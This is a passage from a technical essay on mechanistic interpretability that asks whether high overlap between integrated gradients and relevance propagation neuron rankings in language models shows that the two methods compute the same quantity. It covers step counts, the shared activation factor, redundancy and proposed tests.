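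If an IG implementation moves all of a layer's activations at once, its scores no longer equal patching effects, which may help or hurt in a circuit test. Moving them together gives credit to redundant neurons within the layer, as in the example. But the test ablates neurons in every layer, and moving one layer's activations leaves the earlier layers at their ordinary values, so two redundant neurons in different layers can still both score too low. Moving the inputs changes all the layers together, and on the edge benchmark it gave a lower error than moving the activations (0.10 against 0.16). Plain EAP, which moves nothing, had a lower error than either, so joint movement does not always help.

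Numerical error is a problem at five steps. Going from five to ten raised IG's average CPR from 0.82 to 1.30, and on indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-0.5B it rose from chance level to 1.37. Going from ten to thirty changed almost nothing. Ten steps were probably enough because the results were averaged over examples. In the earlier case, where the metric makes its whole rise of 1 within 5 percent of the path, ten steps give an estimate of either 2 or 0. If the position of the rise varies evenly across examples, each estimate occurs half the time, and the average over 300 independent pairs is typically within about 6 percent of the correct value. If the rise came at the same place in every example, averaging would not reduce the error.

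These step counts come from experiments on attention heads and MLP blocks, where IG interpolated the inputs. For neurons in Llama, Arora and colleagues interpolated the activations and used ten steps, so it is unknown how much of RelP's advantage there would remain if IG used more steps.

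## Does overlap show that the methods compute the same quantity?

When integrated gradients (IG) and relevance propagation (LRP) select nearly the same neurons, at least four claims fit the result:

- The methods give every neuron the same score.
- They estimate one quantity, the estimand, with different errors.
- Their scores differ but put the neurons in the same order.
- The same neurons come out on top for some other reason, such as unusually large activations.

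Two methods that give the same scores also give the same ranking and select the same top neurons, but the same top neurons can come from different rankings, and the same ranking can come from different scores. In the earlier example g × u, IG ranks the two neurons the same way whether it moves them one at a time or together. A neuron's score is the effect of removing it in the first case and its share of the joint effect in the second.

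IG and the half rule don't always give equal scores, because they divide the credit for a product of three factors differently. The scores can still be nearly equal for a particular circuit.

The claim that both methods estimate the same quantity is harder to test. It is meaningful only if that quantity is defined independently of both scores. Otherwise, one could define it as the average of the two scores and call any differences from it errors. The patching effect is defined independently of the scores, and so is a neuron's share of the effect of patching its whole layer, if one specifies how to divide that effect.

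### The argument from overlap

The case for a common estimand rests on three premises:

1. The overlap is far above chance and close to the noise ceiling.
2. The methods could have disagreed.
3. Nothing but the neurons' true importance explains the agreement.

If all three hold, it is reasonable to conclude that both methods measure importance. The strength of the argument depends on how likely a high overlap would be if the methods computed different quantities. Suppose the probability of a high overlap is 0.9 if they compute the same quantity. If the probability is 0.1 when they compute different quantities, observing a high overlap raises the odds that they compute the same quantity from even to 9 to 1. If it is 0.6, the odds rise only to 3 to 2.

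### How high the overlap is

In pythia-1b, the overlap is far above chance, but its noise ceiling is unknown. The overlap for refusals is far too low to support the argument.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the two methods on individual neurons in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks include addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. The researchers took the top 10 percent of neurons for each of 1,000 examples per task, then formed a circuit from the neurons selected in at least half of the examples. The IG and RelP circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.16, so about 28 percent of each circuit was also in the other. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the overlap was 0.23.

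The average IG circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained only 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.005. An overlap of 0.16 is well above chance, but far below the 0.79 in pythia-1b. Only the addition circuits had an overlap above 0.3, and the methods' scores for heads and blocks correlated at more than about 0.4 only in the two Llama models.

Several details of the comparison could have lowered the overlap:

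- IG used five steps between the two prompts' embeddings, which were too few on the benchmark of heads and MLP blocks.
- RelP took its gradient from the corrupted prompt, while IG averaged over the path between the prompts.
- All five models have gated MLPs, where the half rule can reduce RelP scores.
- The reported correlations compare IG's scores with the absolute values of RelP's. If the researchers selected circuits the same way, a component with a large negative score could enter only the RelP circuit.

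Many neurons were also close to the cut-off. When the researchers required a neuron to appear in three quarters of the examples instead of half, the neuron circuits shrank by 80 to 90 percent. Moderate changes in scores could therefore have removed most of the neurons from the original circuits.

The overlap is therefore high enough for the argument in only one model and for one behaviour. This limits what the argument could establish even if the other premises were true, though the pythia-1b result still matters.

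### Both scores multiply by the same activation

High overlap may be weak evidence that the two methods compute the same quantity, because their scores share a factor. Both multiply the neuron's change from its baseline, a − b, by some version of a slope, so a neuron whose activation changes a lot tends to score high under both methods, even if their slopes differ. The methods can still give different results, as they did on refusals.

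To see how much agreement this can produce, take the logarithm of each score's absolute value, which turns the product into a sum:

log |score| = log |a − b| + log |slope|

Let A be the variance of log |a − b| across neurons, and let each method's log slope have variance G. Suppose that the two log slopes are independent of each other and of the activations. The covariance of the log scores is then A, and each log score has variance A + G, so their correlation is

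A / (A + G)

With A = 3 and G = 1, the correlation is 0.75, even though the slopes have nothing in common. If the log slopes have a correlation of r, the correlation of the log scores is

(A + rG) / (A + G)

With the same variances, changing the slopes from uncorrelated to perfectly correlated raises this correlation only from 0.75 to 1. A high correlation between the scores is therefore compatible with nearly any degree of disagreement about the slopes.

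This effect is weaker at the top of a ranking. If the log scores are normally distributed, two rankings of pythia-1b's 131,072 neurons with a correlation of 0.75 would share about 9 of their top 50. To share 44, they would need a correlation of about 0.997. If the slopes are unrelated, that correlation would require A to be roughly 300 times G.

The normal distribution may be a poor model of the few neurons that matter most. Suppose 44 neurons change 100 times as much as any other neuron. Both methods would then put all 44 in their top 50, as long as the largest slope was less than 100 times the smallest. The shared factor could then produce the observed overlap, so answering the question requires checking the actual activations.

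The most direct check is to divide each score by a − b and compare the results, which are average slopes for IG and propagation coefficients for RelP. If the two are still closely correlated among the high-scoring neurons, the agreement does not come from the activation alone. This requires no new model runs if the researchers kept the scores and activations, though they should leave out neurons whose activation barely changes.

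A defender of the argument can reply that the activation difference belongs in any measure of a neuron's effect. If a equals b, patching the neuron changes nothing, so a score of zero is correct. There is some evidence that activation size carries useful information. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that work together on many prompts. They scored neurons by the absolute value of activation × gradient, linked neurons that often scored high on the same prompts, and divided the resulting network into groups.

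A prompt counted as explained if a group of neurons passed two main tests in some set of layers. Removing the group had to change the next-token probabilities substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers had to leave the probabilities largely intact. Removing all the MLP neurons in those layers also had to affect the probabilities. The table compares several ways of scoring neurons on the same 852,263 prompts.

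| Score used to form groups | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Activation × gradient, neurons shuffled between groups | 2.91% |

Multiplying the ordinary gradient by the activation improved the ranking, but ranking by activation alone did no better than shuffling neurons between groups. If IG and LRP agreed only because of the activation, they would probably agree on a poor list. Because the experiment used the ordinary gradient, it does not show how much the activation contributes to IG or RelP rankings.

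The reply therefore justifies using the factor a − b, but agreement about that factor isn't evidence that the methods compute the same quantity, because both take it from the same forward passes. The methods differ in what they substitute for the ordinary gradient, so the overlap supports a common estimand only if it shows that those substitutes agree.

Integrated gradients and relevance propagation treat few operations differently in pythia-1b, so there are fewer ways for their slopes to differ. If the path from a neuron to the output is also nearly linear, a high overlap is good evidence that the scores are nearly equal in this circuit, but not in circuits where that path is nonlinear.

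### Other reasons for agreement

Two methods can agree exactly and both misjudge the effect of removing a neuron. With the earlier metric min(1, g + u) + 0.3h, joint IG and RelP can both rank the redundant neurons g and u above h, while patching ranks h first. The two methods agree here because they give credit to redundant neurons in the same way. Someone who wants each neuron's share of a joint effect would consider both methods right, so the agreement does not show which quantity they measure.

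Some neurons contribute to nearly all predictions, so any reasonable method is likely to select them. Shilov and colleagues listed the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer for every prompt. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so a neuron would appear on 0.035 percent of its layer's lists by chance. Seventeen neurons appeared on more than 20 percent, and Shilov and colleagues removed these "always on" neurons from their groups. Arora and colleagues manually excluded 12 neurons from their circuits for questions about state capitals, perhaps for a similar reason.

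If two top-50 lists shared 17 such neurons and nothing else, their Jaccard overlap would be 17/83, or 0.20. That is higher than the overlap in either method's comparison on refusals, but much lower than the 0.79 in pythia-1b.

In pythia-1b, RelP selected the same 50 neurons with a counterfactual baseline as with a baseline of zero, which is a stronger reason to reject this explanation. All 50 must therefore respond to the difference between singular and plural subjects. They may respond to other things too, but RelP did not select them for general activity alone.

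The problem is greater for attention heads and MLP blocks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the IG circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, more than twice the overlap between IG and RelP on the same task. Removing a different task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Two methods can therefore select the same heads and blocks because the model needs them for many tasks.

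Neuron circuits were much more task-specific. Different tasks shared almost no neurons, apart from the two sets of science questions. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy more than removing another task's neurons did, by 29.4 points under IG and 26.8 points under RelP. A simple control would measure the overlap between the IG list for one behaviour and the RelP list for an unrelated one. Subtracting that from the overlap between the two lists for the same behaviour would give the agreement specific to that behaviour.

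The architecture and the input text might also produce overlap without any learned mechanism. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) compared a trained Mistral 7B with a copy that had random weights in *Modularity in Transformers*. For each of several kinds of text, such as legal documents or computer code, they selected neurons by comparing each neuron's average absolute activation on that text with its average on a general collection. They then measured how much the selections for different kinds of text overlapped.

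The pattern of overlaps was similar in the two models, although the amounts differed. Overlap between related kinds of text, such as medical abstracts and descriptions of health research, stayed the same or increased after training, while overlap between unrelated kinds usually fell. Some of the structure in these selections can therefore be explained without training.

This result is a reason to run an untrained control, but it does not replace one, because Pochinkov and colleagues selected neurons by activation, not by IG or LRP, and compared tasks instead of methods. They also used only one random initialisation.

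The Pythia models provide a control because their developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Yao and colleagues found that at training steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred singular verbs, and each got less than 2 percent of the test pairs right. If IG and RelP already shared most of their top 50 neurons at those steps, their overlap could not depend on a working agreement circuit.

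High overlap in an early checkpoint that has not learned agreement could mean that both methods measure importance correctly, or that they agree for some unrelated reason. The first is possible because neurons in that checkpoint still influence its preference for *is* over *are*. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to patch some of the checkpoint's neurons as well. If neither score predicted the patching effects, the methods would be agreeing for a reason unrelated to importance.

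### Agreement as a test of a method

Researchers had a similar debate earlier about input tokens. Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions, partly because the weights correlated weakly with gradient × input and with the effect of leaving out single words. Later researchers cited higher agreement with such methods as evidence that their explanations had improved. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and object that no method is an established standard for judging the others.

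They tested DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five datasets for judging film reviews or comparing pairs of sentences. For 500 texts from each dataset, they ranked the input tokens with several methods and measured agreement with Kendall's τ. τ is the fraction of token pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the fraction in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

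| Methods | Kendall's τ across datasets | Token pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| IG and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 | 52 to 61% |
| IG and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 70 to 77% |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 to 0.60 | 73 to 80% |

Grad-SHAP builds on IG, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. The methods therefore agreed most with closely related methods, as one would expect if similar construction produces agreement. Such pairs may also estimate similar quantities, but a high τ cannot show whether they agree because they estimate the same quantity or because they make the same mistakes.

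The low figures for IG and DeepLIFT matter here because DeepLIFT is closely related to LRP. They also qualify Ancona and colleagues' earlier finding that DeepLIFT usually approximated IG well. Agreement between methods was generally much lower on DistilBERT than on an LSTM, so a result from one architecture is weak evidence about another. However, the scores are for input tokens, and ranking the tokens in a short text is a very different problem from ranking 100,000 neurons in a model.

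Neely and colleagues recommend checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task. That may suit a content moderator who wants to know which words caused a post's removal. It is much less useful for neurons, because people have no prior intuition about which of thousands of hidden activations should matter. Interventions are a better standard. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also looked beyond overlap in their 2024 paper *Have Faith in Faithfulness: Going Beyond Circuit Overlap When Finding Model Mechanisms*.

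*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* illustrates that two methods can find about equally important circuits with little overlap. It compares the accuracy lost by setting each neuron circuit to zero with the accuracy lost by zeroing the same number of random neurons. As a fraction of the model's normal accuracy, the extra loss from zeroing the circuit averaged 0.49 for IG circuits and 0.50 for RelP circuits, although the average overlap between the circuits was only 0.16.

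Equal average damage does not prove that the neurons unique to each method were equally important. The shared neurons, about 28 percent of each circuit, might account for most of the damage in both cases. Equal averages can also hide differences between tasks and models.

### Low overlap does not rule out a common estimand

Two accurate methods can select different neurons if many neurons are about equally important. Suppose that 1,000 neurons have the same effect, larger than that of any other neuron, and that each method's scores contain tiny, independent errors. The two methods' top-100 lists would share only about 10 neurons, for a Jaccard overlap of about 10/190, or 0.05.

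The same could happen on a larger scale with refusals. If the number of weight rows with practically the same effect were ten times the length of each list, the two lists would have an overlap of about 0.053, which is within the range that Eswar and colleagues measured. The low overlap therefore does not prove that IG and LRP estimate different quantities, although there is no evidence that so many rows are tied.

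Redundancy makes such ties more likely. One group that Shilov and colleagues found has six neurons, in layers 2 to 14, that help the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after *an*. They removed nearly all the other MLP neurons in the six layers, then tried every combination of the six. They measured the damage as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered next-token probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities are unchanged.

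| Neurons kept from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one neuron barely changes the prediction, so the individual patching effects are all close to zero, and small errors can easily change their order. Yet removing the whole group ruins the prediction. The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one present, but adds little when the others are there too.

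Two methods could even choose pairs with no neuron in common and both succeed. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 work well together. The layer-14 neuron gives a divergence below 0.5 with four of its five possible partners, and at least two of those four are neither the layer-5 nor the layer-12 neuron. A method that paired the layer-14 neuron with one of those two would have zero overlap with a method that picked the neurons in layers 5 and 12.

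Not every group behaves this way. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so redundancy would not explain a disagreement between IG and LRP about that neuron.

Two methods that estimate the same quantity can also correlate weakly if both are inaccurate. If each method's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with that quantity and their errors are unrelated, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This happens to be the average rank correlation that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports for heads and MLP blocks.

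But the more error we allow for, the less useful it is to claim that the methods estimate the same quantity. On Qwen3-8B, LRP's list for hate-related prompts was much closer to LRP's list for crime than to IG's list for hate. If the methods estimate the same quantity there, each must have stable errors that affect the ranking more than the real differences between the rows near the top. Either list would then be a poor guide to which rows have the largest effects.

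### Tests that would separate the claims

Each column of the table below shows the result to expect if one claim is true. The last column covers the claim that large activations produce the shared set of top neurons.

| Test | Equal scores | Common estimand, different errors | Equal rankings | Shared top set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More IG steps and prompts | Scores converge | Scores move closer until RelP's fixed error dominates | Rankings converge, scores still differ | Overlap stays high at the top, but not further down |
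| Gradient × activation as a third method | Differs from both by the same amount | Is further from both if its error is larger | Has the same rank differences from both | Shares as many top neurons with each as they share with each other |
| Gradients shuffled among neurons | Overlap falls | Overlap falls | Overlap falls | Overlap stays high |
| Network rewritten with the same function | RelP scores stay the same | RelP scores change only within their error | RelP ranking stays the same | RelP ranking changes where activations do not dominate |
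| Built network with known redundancy | Both give each neuron the same score | Both come close to the known value | Both put the neurons in the same order | Overlap depends on the activation sizes chosen |
| Patching neurons on only one list | No such neurons exist | Effects are similar for both lists | No such neurons exist | Effects can differ greatly between lists |

*Matryoshka Attribution* has already varied the number of IG steps for heads and MLP blocks, and Eswar and colleagues have varied the number of text passages for weight rows. No one has yet checked whether the overlap between IG and RelP on neurons rises with the number of steps. If the overlap stops rising well below the noise ceiling, numerical error cannot explain the remaining gap.

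Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested gradient × activation and RelP, but not IG. Adding gradient × activation to the pythia-1b comparison would take little compute. If it also shared about 44 of the top 50 neurons with IG, replacing the plain gradient would make little difference at the top of this ranking. That would mean either that the circuit is nearly linear or that the activation dominates the scores, and shuffling the gradients would help to tell which.

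A **shuffled-gradient test** would keep each neuron's activation difference but multiply it by the slope of a randomly chosen neuron from the same layer, with separate shuffles for IG and RelP. Shuffling within layers preserves each method's tendency to select neurons at certain depths, so the test would also measure how much of the overlap comes from layers. If the overlap stayed nearly as high after shuffling, the original overlap would be no evidence that the two methods compute equal scores, because it would arise even when the slopes cannot agree. The scores could still be equal. The published overlaps have not been tested this way.

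You and colleagues ran this test on small digit classifiers, where rewriting the network changed AttnLRP's pixel scores but not IG's. To compare hidden neurons, the rewrite must change only the computation after the scored layer, so that both networks have the same neurons. The effect of such a rewrite on overlap in a language model has not been tested.

A researcher can create known redundancy in a built network by copying a neuron and halving both copies' output weights. This leaves the network's function unchanged, and the chosen estimand determines the correct score for each copy. If the path to the output is linear, each copy should get half of the original score. If a later unit caps their combined contribution, patching either copy alone may have no effect, and the two estimands discussed above give different answers. The group for *an* in Llama 3.1 8B offers a natural test, since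 its members' separate and joint effects are already known.

Eswar and colleagues removed weight rows that only one method ranked in its lowest 30 percent. The damage to Llama 3.1 8B was almost equal for the two methods, as we would expect if both estimate the same quantity with different errors, but removing the rows that only LRP ranked that low did more damage to Qwen3-8B. Both results concern low-ranked rows, so they do not show how the methods compare on the rows ranked highest.

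In pythia-1b, IG and RelP each have six neurons in their top 50 that the other lacks. Patching these 12 neurons one at a time would take 12 to 24 seconds at the speed Yao and colleagues report. If all 12 have effects similar to those of the shared neurons ranked around fiftieth, they are probably near-ties. If one method's six have clear effects and the other's have none, the methods differ in accuracy. Researchers should also patch each group of six together, because neurons can be redundant.

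A larger sample of patched neurons would allow a more direct test of whether the methods make the same errors. Let c be the correlation between IG and RelP scores, and let p and q be their correlations with measured patching effects. If both methods estimate the patching effect with unrelated errors, c should equal p × q. The correlation that remains after accounting for the patching effect is

(c − pq) / √((1 − p²)(1 − q²))

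If both scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the patching effects, unrelated errors would give a correlation of 0.64 between the scores. If the observed correlation is 0.95, the partial correlation between the scores, controlling for the patching effects, is 0.31/0.36, or 0.86. The scores therefore share much of the variation that the patching effects don't explain.

The correlation that remains after accounting for single-neuron patching could come from an error common to both methods, or from both estimating a different quantity, such as a neuron's share of a joint effect. To find out, researchers could repeat the calculation with another measured effect in place of single-neuron patching, such as the average effect of removing a neuron after a random set of other neurons in its layer has been removed. If the remaining correlation then falls close to zero, the methods agree because both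 estimate something like that average. If it stays high, they share an error that neither intervention explains.
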